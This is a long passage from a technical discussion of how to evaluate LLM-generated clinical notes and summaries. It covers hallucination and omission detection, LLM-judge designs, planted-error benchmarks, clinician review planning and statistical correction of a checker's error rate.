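| Facts flagged | 11.79% | 0.08% |

The first figure is about 150 times the second, but this doesn't show that the hospital product is 150 times worse, because the challenge model had a far easier task. It was not a zero-shot system, and its training and test conversations came from the same generator. Everything it needed was in one short recording, while the hospital tool had to summarise real charts containing copied text, abbreviations and contradictions.

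The definitions also differ, because the challenge counted contradictions separately from hallucinations. Including them raises the rate from 0.08% to 0.24%. If each note had 60 claims with independent errors, about 13% of notes would have at least one error, which is less impressive than 0.08% suggests. BeTraC's *Beyond Transcription Challenge*, the organisers' page, reports hallucination rates of 99–100% for earlier models that worked directly from audio on the same collection. Those figures are probably the share of notes with at least one hallucination, since it is unlikely that every claim in a summary would be false.

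The two checkers could also be wrong in different directions. Gemma flagged only 0.08% of claims, so its false alarm rate can hardly be higher than that. But the low figure doesn't limit how many errors it missed. Gemma might have caught nearly all the invented claims or only half of them, so the low figure could be due to a lenient checker instead of an excellent summariser. In the hospital study, false alarms could account for a large part of the 11.79%.

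The validation of the hospital detector doesn't settle how much of the measured rate is detector error. Bodanki and colleagues developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it matched physicians on 96.95% of 295 facts and disagreed on nine. If the larger set followed the same pattern, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were misses. Five summaries are also too few to represent 671, because facts from one summary tend to share the same difficulties. Yesil Science writes that the tool "fabricated" nearly one fact in eight, which goes further than the evidence. A flag means only that the detector found no support, so the fact may be an invention, a misreading, or a true statement whose evidence the detector missed.

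Even a rate of 8.7% is still worrying, because a summary of 60 facts would contain about five unsupported ones. The tool was also unstable, and when it summarised the same chart twice, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Resampling would have flagged most of these summaries, but some of the differences may come from choosing different true facts from a long record.

The summaries drew on a mean of 5.8% of the available notes. Much of a chart is repetition, so a good summary might draw on few notes. A statement check tests only what the summary includes, so it can't show whether the other 94% of the notes contained something important.

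## Finding required content that is missing

Suppose a prompt contains the rule "List all current medicines", and the patient takes amlodipine, metformin and ibuprofen, but the summary lists only amlodipine and metformin. Checking each statement against the source finds no errors, and a validator finds text under the right heading. To notice that ibuprofen is missing, a checker needs its own list of the patient's current medicines.

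A summary can therefore pass every check described so far by leaving things out. This version of the telephone note has 19 words and no false statement:

> History: 34-year-old woman with burning when passing urine. Examination: Not documented. Allergies: Not documented. Plan: Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days.

The note omits the diagnosis, the advice to call back, and the patient's lack of fever. An evaluator who counted only unsupported statements would still rank it above a complete note with one small error.

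Omissions are common in real summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations. In the discharge summaries that Dua and colleagues studied, physicians had included 6,301 facts that the earlier notes supported, and Llama-3.3-70B left out 4,210 of them. Many of those omissions were probably reasonable, since two doctors would not pick the same facts either. The hard part of testing for omissions is deciding which ones matter.

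### Asking a judge what is missing

The obvious test is to give an LLM judge the transcript and the note and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues measured how well this works in the August 2026 study that also audited the reference notes. They took clinicians' notes, corrected them against the transcripts, and made 500 copies with one known error each. They removed a fact from 298 copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

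Removing a fact completely was hard because 32% of the mapped facts appeared in more than one place in the note. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 55 failed verification, mostly because the fact remained somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes partial removals, where a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remains.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which combined three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. They scored each design by paired discrimination. The judge rates the flawed note and its complete twin separately, and the measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower rating *s*, with ties counting as half:

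$$D = P(s_{\text{flawed}} < s_{\text{complete}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{flawed}} = s_{\text{complete}})$$

Guessing would score 0.5. The eight judge designs scored from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The 0.50 is unsurprising because that design was not instructed to check completeness. The 0.63 is more worrying because that judge was explicitly instructed to look for missing content and had eight attempts.

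Even 0.63 overstates how well the judge would work in a clinic, where a note has no complete twin to compare it with. Suppose a judge gives a flawed note 7 and its twin 8. It ranks that pair correctly, but if complete notes from other consultations also get 7, no cut-off separates flawed notes from complete ones. The area under the curve (AUC) accounts for this by comparing each flawed note with complete notes from any consultation, and the best design's score fell to 0.575 on that measure. At its own cut-off, that design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, which is close to useless. Two yes-or-no designs flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of complete notes.

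The exact rates depend on the judge model. With a Gemini model, one design caught about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms, although the gap in detection between omissions and added content remained. The eight designs also did not let the judge reason before answering. Allowing reasoning raised one completeness judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in a smaller held-out set, and also improved performance on added or altered content. No outside clinician labelled the omissions, so independent evidence matters.

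*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell if chatbot answers to medical questions were complete. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Clinicians using the judges' ratings to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. More detailed rubrics and worked examples made the judges flag more answers but didn't help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. Judging these answers is harder than checking a summary in one respect, because the judge has to know what a good answer would contain, whereas everything a summary should contain is in the source.

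Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, suggest that language models miss omissions because their attention mechanism draws on tokens in the input, and a gap has no token. They gave models a document, such as a poem, and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Models that easily found inserted lines did much worse at this. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line had been removed, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where the gap is. An evaluator couldn't add such markers to a summary without already knowing what was missing.

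### Turning one open question into many closed ones

What an evaluator can do is supply the thing to look for. The better of the two methods that Fox and colleagues tested for explaining its flags is a pipeline with four steps:

1. List the facts that the transcript establishes, without showing the model the note. This gave about 39 facts per consultation.
2. Delete duplicates and unsupported items, and grade the importance of each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
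3. Ask of each fact whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. Flag the note if any critical fact is absent.

Most of the benefit comes from step 3. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79.

Step 2 needs written rules for grading importance. Two models that graded without them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A different pair of models reached 0.66 using the rubric from the scribe census. Critical facts under that rubric include a drug allergy, a working diagnosis, advice on when to return, and a negative finding that justifies the treatment.

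Step 4 matters because one missing fact barely changes the average over a list of about 38, even if that fact is the allergy. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On a held-out set, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same false alarm rate.

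The other method puts the procedure into a single prompt, which tells the model to list the facts, check each one and return a score out of 10. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. An automatic optimiser wrote this prompt, and it worked well only when the model was allowed to reason.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
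| Critical omissions that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Flagged when the fact was restated elsewhere | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its grade | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The pipeline and the single prompt both miss most omissions. The pipeline passes three-quarters of the notes that have one. The single prompt passes nearly two-thirds of them, and it passes 41% of the notes with a critical omission. If 30% of a clinic's notes had an omission of this kind, about 25% of the notes that passed the pipeline would still have one, as would about 22% of those that passed the single prompt. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a note is complete. A flag is stronger evidence that something is missing, since about 80% of the pipeline's flags and 72% of the prompt's would be correct in the same example.

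The pipeline may have had an unfair advantage, because it repeats the procedure that built the benchmark and uses the same model to list the facts. But a cruder fact-by-fact checker, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, did just as well in the paired test, so the advantage was probably small.

Real notes are a more serious problem. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those the review panel had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the flags on cleared notes must be real omissions, because the panel rejected any candidate omission if it could defend leaving the content out. Still, a clinic can't copy the published cut-offs and has to set its own, using notes that someone has confirmed to be complete.

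Both methods fail to detect a missing fact when the note also states it elsewhere. In 55 of 61 such cases, the remaining mention was under a different heading, for example an allergy missing from "Allergies" but mentioned in the plan. A doctor who looks only under "Allergies" would miss it, though some readers would consider the note complete. Asking whether the fact appears under the right heading might catch these cases, but Fox and colleagues did not test this.

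Looking for missing content does not replace the statement check, because a note can include everything on the list and still contain many invented details, such as an examination that never took place.

### Long records and the price of catching more

A hospital record has too many facts to check one by one. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 3,500 admissions to predict which sentences clinicians carry into their own summaries. The model ranks the sentences of a new record, and an LLM checks whether the draft covers the top 100. Two clinicians reviewed ten suspected omissions per summary for 25 admissions. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten when the small model ranked the sentences, compared with 3.32 when an LLM judged importance instead. Both clinicians agreed on only 2.84 omissions with the small model and 0.68 with the LLM.

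The study did not measure how many omissions the system missed. The system needs an archive of clinicians' summaries, which doesn't exist for a new type of report, and it learns those clinicians' habitual omissions.

It is possible to catch nearly all omissions if someone is willing to read a lot. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had an LLM score every source sentence for importance and for coverage by the summary, then set both cut-offs on labelled documents so that no more than 15% of omissions would go unseen on average, with 95% confidence. The smallest number of documents *n* that can support this claim satisfies

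$$(1 - 0.15)^n \le 0.05$$

which gives 19. The method found 89% to 92% of the labelled omissions, but it showed the reviewer between 26% and 72% of all the sentences in the source. With Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run locally, the share was 74% to 84% on the two datasets tested, and the reviewer might as well read the whole source.

Much of this burden comes from the labels. GPT-5 had marked 49% of the sentences in one set of hospital records as important and missing, and 61% in another. A summary that included them all would not shorten the records much. For consultations from ACI-Bench, it marked 11%, and the method showed the reviewer 29% of the transcript. An evaluator who calls every relevant fact "required" will get a long list of omissions with little indication of which ones to fix.

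### Key facts named by clinicians

Clinicians can choose the facts that a summary should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), senior physicians chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis or a change in treatment. Ten LLM judges then voted on whether a summary contained each fact.

The LLM jury's vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, while a single physician agreed with the majority of the other six at 0.67. The difference could be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.02 on summaries from a second model, so the jury is about as good as one physician. LLM judges do far worse when asked what is missing, which fits the benchmark result that they handle closed questions much better. Three of the jury's models together also did about as well as a single physician, at lower cost.

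By this measure, GPT-4o with a single prompt included only 48% of the key facts. A procedure that went through the notes one at a time raised this to 65%. Both figures may understate performance, because the physicians picked the facts from the original discharge summary, which can contain decisions not in the earlier notes.

A clinic without reference reports has to choose the facts from the source, which avoids this problem but takes longer. The clinician should choose them before reading the model's summary, or the summary's selection will influence theirs. Three facts per patient also leave a lot untested, and Grolleau and colleagues point out that their method can't detect the omission of a fact that nobody named.

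### Facts computed from measurements

When the source is a set of measurements, a program can produce the list and no clinician has to annotate anything. Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, used data from people with dementia whose homes had sensors and devices for measuring vital signs. Their program recorded an abnormal event whenever a vital sign left its normal range, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90, and a sustained event if this lasted at least 30 minutes. For each of 100 patient-days they calculated

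$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{listed events that the summary mentions}}{\text{all listed events}}$$

Coverage is the share of available measurement types that the summary mentions at all. GPT-4o-mini rated clarity from 1 to 5.

| Model | Input | Abnormal events recalled | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Raw readings | 0% | 46% | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Computed statistics | 18.8% | 99% | 3.4 |
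| Llama-3-8B | Raw readings | 0% | 41% | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Computed statistics | 33.3% | 94% | 4.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Charts | 45.7% | 100% | 2.7 |

Given only an instruction and the raw readings, the 3-billion-parameter model mentioned none of the abnormal events, though its summaries read reasonably well. A summary got credit for an event only if it named the vital sign and called it abnormal, so "heart rate 112" alone would probably not count. This strict scoring can't explain the whole result, because the same model reached 18.8% under the same rules when it received averages, extremes and abnormality indicators. Gemini's lead may come from the charts or simply from its being a stronger model. Gemini also recalled every sustained event, but all the scores for sustained events were multiples of 20%, so there may have been only a few such events.

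The 8-billion-parameter model left out two-thirds of the events even though its input included indicators of what was abnormal. A program that can compute an event can also write it into the summary, which looks safer than asking a small local model to mention it.

If the prescribing system holds a current list of medicines, a program can check for them the same way, searching the summary for each drug by brand and generic name. It would notice if the summary left out amlodipine, but not the ibuprofen if the patient bought it at a pharmacy and only mentioned it to the doctor, so the list from the transcript is still necessary.

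### A fact list for the telephone note

The telephone call establishes ten facts. The table shows each fact's grade under the rubric above and whether it appears in three notes: the 19-word version, the model's original output, and the version after one repair.

| Fact | Grade | 19-word note | Original output | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34-year-old woman | Supporting | Present | Present | Present |
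| Burning when passing urine | Supporting | Present | Present | Present |
| Passing urine more often | Supporting | Absent | Present | Present |
| Symptoms for three days | Supporting | Absent | Present | Present |
| No fever | Critical | Absent | Present | Present |
| No back pain | Critical | Absent | Present | Present |
| Not pregnant | Critical | Absent | Present | Present |
| Urinary tract infection likely | Critical | Absent | Present | Partial |
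| Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days | Critical | Present | Present | Present |
| Call back the same day if fever or back pain develops | Critical | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The three negatives are critical because they support treating this as a simple infection. A clinician might grade one or two facts differently.

All three notes fail. The original output contains nine of the ten facts, so a 90% cut-off would have passed it even though it omits the advice to call back. A word search would also have passed it, because "fever" and "back pain" appear under "History". The checker has to look for the advice itself. Only the corrected 49-word version contains all ten facts, which shows that the 50-word limit is achievable. If the critical facts alone had needed 60 words, the clinic would have had to change the limit, because no model could have met both requirements.

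Allergies are not on the list because neither speaker mentioned them. The doctor's failure to ask about them is a fault in the consultation, and testing the summary can't correct it.

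## Measuring the checkers with planted errors and clinician review

A checker may flag nothing because the notes have no errors or because it missed them. Suppose 10% of a clinic's notes contain an unsupported statement, and a checker reads 100 notes. If it detects 80% of the faulty ones, the chance that it flags none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. If it detects only 20%, the chance is 13%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that monitor customer-service agents, concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate unless there is human data on what the judge misses.

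High agreement with clinicians, such as VeriFact's, doesn't show that a checker catches unsafe notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives an example in which five of 100 notes are unsafe. One judge misses all five, while another catches all five but wrongly flags five safe notes, so both agree with clinicians on 95 notes.

An evaluator therefore has to measure a checker's sensitivity and false alarm rate separately. Measuring sensitivity requires known errors, which the evaluator can plant or ask clinicians to find.

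### Planting errors

The obvious place to plant an error is the summary. Medical students did this by hand for Medec-UW, a test set described in *MedHal* (2025), by changing a diagnosis, a treatment or the organism behind an infection. The alternative is to leave the summary alone and change the source. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, call their version of this Leave-N-out:

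1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet splits a clinician's note from ACI-Bench into single facts and picks *N* of them.
2. It rewrites the transcript so that those facts no longer appear and the conversation still sounds natural.
3. Medical scribes check the new transcript and correct it.
4. The note stays the same, so *N* more of its statements now lack support.

If the note reports knee pain, for example, the patient in the rewritten transcript never mentions a knee. The team made 570 transcripts this way, and the scribes had to correct 428 lines, or about three for every four transcripts. This method leaves the unsupported statement in the clinician's own words, so a checker can't find it by noticing an awkward edit.

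BN and colleagues also collected natural errors from four models that summarised consultations under simple, medium and complex prompts. Clinical scribes classified each statement as a hallucination, an inference, a misunderstanding or correct. The standard was literal, because inferences counted as errors along with hallucinations and misunderstandings.

The table shows the correlation between each detector's output and the number of errors. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell exactly together, and 0 means they were unrelated.

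| Detector | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| SummaC, an entailment model | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| FENICE, which extracts claims and tests entailment | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| LLM asked to count unsupported facts | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| LLM looking up each summary fact in the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| LLM comparing a list of summary facts with a list of transcript facts | 0.43 | 0.36 |
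| The same two lists, compared by BioBERT vectors | 0.42 | 0.37 |

An evaluator who chose a detector by its success on removed facts would pick FENICE, which is nearly useless on natural errors. BN and colleagues conclude that performance on induced errors does not reliably predict performance on natural ones. Their own list-based methods did perform well on both, so planted errors are still informative, but the planted-error scores in the left-hand column don't show which of the three leading methods would fail on natural errors.

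The gap probably arises because removing a fact leaves nothing in the transcript on that subject, whereas many natural errors distort something the transcript does contain, for example by recording a planned test as done. The poor result for looking facts up in the full transcript is more surprising, and BN and colleagues have no firm explanation for it.

Even the best of these correlations are modest, and they are not detection rates. A perfect detector would score below 1 on the removed facts, because ACI-Bench notes contain statements that the original transcripts don't support. The comparison may favour the LLM methods, since the same Claude model chose the facts, rewrote the transcripts and served as the detector.

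### Planted errors for a clinic's own notes

A clinic can plant errors in notes that a clinician has already confirmed. The corrected 49-word telephone note would give these:

| Kind of error | Correct text | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Nitrofurantoin 100 mg | Nitrofurantoin 50 mg |
| Doubt removed | Likely urinary tract infection | Urinary tract infection |
| Invented finding | Examination: Not documented | Examination: Abdomen soft |
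| Silence turned into an answer | Allergies: Not documented | No known drug allergies |
| Advice changed | Call back same day if fever | Call back next week if fever |

Each note should contain one planted error, and the checker should also be run on the unedited version to measure how often it raises false alarms. Most kinds of planted error should be distortions, given the Leave-N-out result. The evaluator should report sensitivity for each kind, because a checker that catches every wrong dose may miss every deletion of the word "likely". If the checker finds 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 71% to 87%. The interval for a single kind with only 20 errors is much wider.

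Someone should also confirm that the planted errors matter. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 reviewers, including five qualified doctors and four medical students, assessed 117 automatically planted errors of 13 types, with two reviewers judging each error. They accepted the error as meaningful in only 80.3% of the 234 judgements, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the errors. If a checker is marked down for ignoring edits that reviewers don't consider meaningful, its sensitivity will look worse than it is.

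### Fifty doctors and 450 notes

Asgari and colleagues ran the largest published clinician review of machine-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. GPT-4 wrote 25 notes under each of 18 set-ups. Fifty doctors reviewed them at £5 a note, after taking an online course and a test that they had to answer correctly. With two doctors per note, the fees come to about £4,500, which is cheap for 12,999 labelled sentences, though it excludes the time of the senior clinicians who settled disagreements. The software highlighted the closest matching sentence in the transcript, which must have saved time, but a reviewer may too readily accept a sentence that only resembles the evidence.

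Of the 191 hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, which denied something established in the consultation. Another 17% mixed up unrelated topics, and 10% gave a cause that nobody had stated. The reviewers graded 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the 1,712 omissions. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan.

Asgari and colleagues used these counts to revise their prompts. Each row of the table compares two sets of 25 notes.

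| Change | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed template and style rules, with "unknown" for missing details | 4 → 1 (major only) | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Extracting facts from the transcript before writing the note | 9 → 54 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Style rules and fixed headings for notes in a structured format | 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

The drops in omissions are convincing, especially the one from 61 to none, but the drop from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance. If the two prompts were equally good, five hallucinations would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time. The increase from nine to 54 with facts extracted first is far too large to be chance, and it is a useful warning because that step sounds like an obvious improvement. In the other two rows, several rules changed at once, so we can't tell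 from the counts which rule helped.

The best results also need testing on new consultations. The set-up with the fewest errors in 18 attempts probably benefited from some luck as well as a good prompt, so its error rate is likely to be higher on new notes. The model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, is also old.

Every author worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts, and the company's own clinicians made the final decision on disputed sentences. The company therefore had an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't make the labels wrong. The article also doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed before that final review, which matters because clinicians often disagree about errors.

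### How far reviewers agree

Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Both coefficients have the form

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate chance. If a share *p* of all answers is "yes", Fleiss' kappa uses *p*² + (1 − *p*)² and AC1 uses 2*p*(1 − *p*).

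In the *When Rubrics Fail* review of planted errors, 80.3% of answers were "yes" and agreement was 69.2%, which gives a kappa of about 0.03 but an AC1 of about 0.55. They differ because kappa counts most agreement on a very common answer as chance, and AC1 counts much less of it that way. An evaluator should report the raw agreement and the share of "yes" answers beside either coefficient. For yes-or-no answers, AC1's chance term can't exceed one half, so the AC1 of 0.24 for two of Bergman's clinicians means they agreed on at most 62% of the flagged errors.

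Overall quality scores can be even less reliable. Several studies of AI scribes have used the PDQI-9, a nine-item scale for rating clinical notes. In 2017, Walker, Wang and Dunlop tested it on emergency department notes and found a correlation of 0.07 between raters, which was indistinguishable from zero. A rater who liked a note tended to score it higher on every item, and the scale failed to separate good notes from poor ones. According to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, researchers at Suki reached a similar view of such scales in a study of 84 paired notes, in which reviewers disagreed even about what a hallucination is. Suki sells a scribe and so has an interest in how people grade scribes, but the 2017 result predates these products.

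Disagreement among clinicians also limits what a comparison with them can show. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians judging whether a visit contained an error agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.26 and with two OpenAI models at 0.28 and 0.31. The models agreed with physicians about as well as another physician would, but agreement this low is little evidence that they were right. In an audit of 124 urology consultations described in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, three urologists using the same guidelines had only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's accuracy depended on which urologist's answers it was scored against.

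Agreement is higher on some tasks. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians who graded answers to questions about patient records reached a kappa of 0.57. An LLM judge matched their majority on 96.2% of 79 answers, but on only 73% of those classed as hallucinations. Since the sample had roughly equal numbers of each error type, the overall figure probably measures only whether the judge and the physicians agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong. An evaluator interested in hallucinations would need the 73% figure.

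### Designing the review

Reviewers should not know which model or prompt produced a note, or what the checker concluded. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. The labels and verdicts agreed closely, but the sample was too small to tell whether seeing the verdicts had influenced the labellers.

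Reviewers also need to see statements that the checker did not flag. If they see only flagged ones, they can estimate how many flags are right but can't find errors the checker missed. Including unflagged statements also makes reviewers less likely to assume that everything on the list is wrong. The two clinicians in the scribe census accepted nearly every item they saw. Adding a few statements known to be correct and a few planted errors would have helped to show whether they were judging accurately or just agreeing.

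At least two clinicians should independently judge some of the same items. Fox and colleagues gave their two clinicians separate samples, which covered more findings but left no way to calculate agreement. A perfect score on a small sample also leaves considerable uncertainty. The 95% interval for the independent clinician's 12 out of 12 extends down to 75.8%.

When a clinician and a checker disagree, the clinician may have overlooked a line in the transcript. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a procedure for reviewing such conflicts, correcting the labels and separating the judge's errors from the human's. A small clinic can do this by showing the other clinician the disputed statement and the relevant passage, without revealing who gave which verdict.

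Reviewers practise before they start labelling. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students labelled errors in 200 patient summaries. They practised on 12 examples, labelled the rest independently and then resolved their differences by discussion, and the team added each clarification to the written protocol. The work took each student 70 hours, or 21 minutes per summary.

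### A plan for 20 clinician hours

At about 20 minutes a note, 20 hours allow 60 readings. Hegselmann and colleagues' sources were shorter than most consultation transcripts, but their protocol had 11 error labels, so the times may roughly balance. The practice notes will show whether the estimate holds. Two clinicians could divide the hours like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Both read the same three practice notes, compare verdicts and revise the review standard | 2 |
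| Each reads 20 notes in full, 10 of which the other also reads | 13.3 |
| Judge 60 single statements from other notes, 40 flagged and 20 unflagged, at 2.5 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Settle disagreements and spot-check the planted errors | 2.2 |

Someone who isn't a clinician can plant the errors, run the checker and strip the labels from the notes.

The clinicians will have read 30 different notes. If nine contain an unsupported statement, the rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 48%. That is enough to show that a model has a serious problem, but not to choose between two similar models. Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 notes again and still got an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. They warn that a sample of this size won't separate two products ten percentage points apart.

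A low error rate is harder to establish. If a share *p* of all notes contain an error, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Notes read, all without error | True rate could still be | Hours at 20 minutes a note |
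|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 33 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |

If clinicians find no errors in 100 summaries, the true share of faulty summaries could still be nearly 3%. That limit assumes they notice every error. If they catch only 80% of faulty summaries, the limit rises to 3.7%.

Random sampling is particularly likely to miss rare risks. If 2% of consultations mention a penicillin allergy, a random sample of 30 notes has a 55% chance of including none of them. The clinic should list high-risk situations in advance, such as telephone consultations, allergies, dose changes and plans the doctor revised aloud, and choose some of the notes from those situations.

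Those notes then need less weight in the overall rate. Suppose 10% of the clinic's notes are on the list, and the clinicians read ten of those and 20 others. They find errors in four of each. The overall rate is

$$0.1 \times \frac{4}{10} + 0.9 \times \frac{4}{20} = 0.22$$

or 22%. Dividing eight by 30 would give 27%, which overstates the rate because dangerous consultations make up a third of the sample and a tenth of the clinic's work.

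Staff can also write consultations about rare situations, as Fox and colleagues did for part of their census. These are useful for testing a known danger but not for estimating an overall rate. Only 18.3% of the notes from their scenarios written to contain traps had a verified failure, compared with 43.4% of those from the recorded PriMock57 consultations, so invented conversations may be easier to summarise than spoken ones.

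### Correcting the checker's rate

The checker can read every note, and the clinicians' work makes it possible to correct its count with the formula given earlier. With sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and a share π of statements unsupported, the share flagged, *q*, is

$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for π gives (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper on disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way for LLM judges.

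The corrected rate depends on *s* and *f*, which the clinic knows only roughly. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 7.25% of all statements and the corrected rate was 3%. Suppose the checker's 80% sensitivity was estimated from 100 planted errors, and its 5% false alarm rate from 18 flags among 360 statements that clinicians judged supported. The table shows the corrected rate when one estimate moves to either end of its 95% interval and the other stays fixed.

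| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 3.0% |
| 71% | 5% | 3.4% |
| 87% | 5% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 7.8% | Below zero |

Uncertainty about the checker's false alarm rate makes the estimated error rate nearly useless here, while uncertainty about its sensitivity hardly matters. Most statements are correct when errors are rare, so a small change in the false alarm rate changes the number of flagged statements more than the real errors do. The clinic would gain more from confirming another few hundred correct statements than from planting another hundred errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a method for dividing the labelling between correct and incorrect statements.

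A corrected rate below zero is a sign of too little data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the false-alarm estimate for a film catalogue was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. If a checker flags 40% of faulty notes and 32% of good ones, the correction divides by only 0.08 and can't produce a reliable rate.

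An evaluator can combine all the uncertainties with a bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studies reviews of scientific papers, redrew its 82 papers at random 10,000 times. Each time, it also redrew the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate from the range consistent with the calibration data, then applied the correction. The middle 95% of the corrected results formed the interval. A clinic should redraw whole consultations, because statements from one consultation tend to be right or wrong together.

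Planted errors can make the corrected rate too low. If the checker finds 80% of planted errors but only 50% of natural ones, the true rate in the example is 5%, not 3%. The natural errors from the 30 notes provide a rough check on this. If the checker caught five of ten, its sensitivity to natural errors could be from about 24% to 76%.

The figures may not transfer to another model or type of note either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that an evaluator can reuse *s* and *f* for a new summariser only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on that summariser's output. In the recommendation study, the judge's error rate varied from 2.3% on films to 21.8% on Amazon products. A checker calibrated on short telephone notes could likewise be less reliable on discharge summaries.

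Another estimator avoids *s* and *f* altogether. It starts with the clinicians' rate on a random sample and adjusts it by how the checker's rate on all the notes differs from its rate on that sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{clinicians' rate on sample} + \lambda\,(\text{checker's rate on all} - \text{checker's rate on sample})$$

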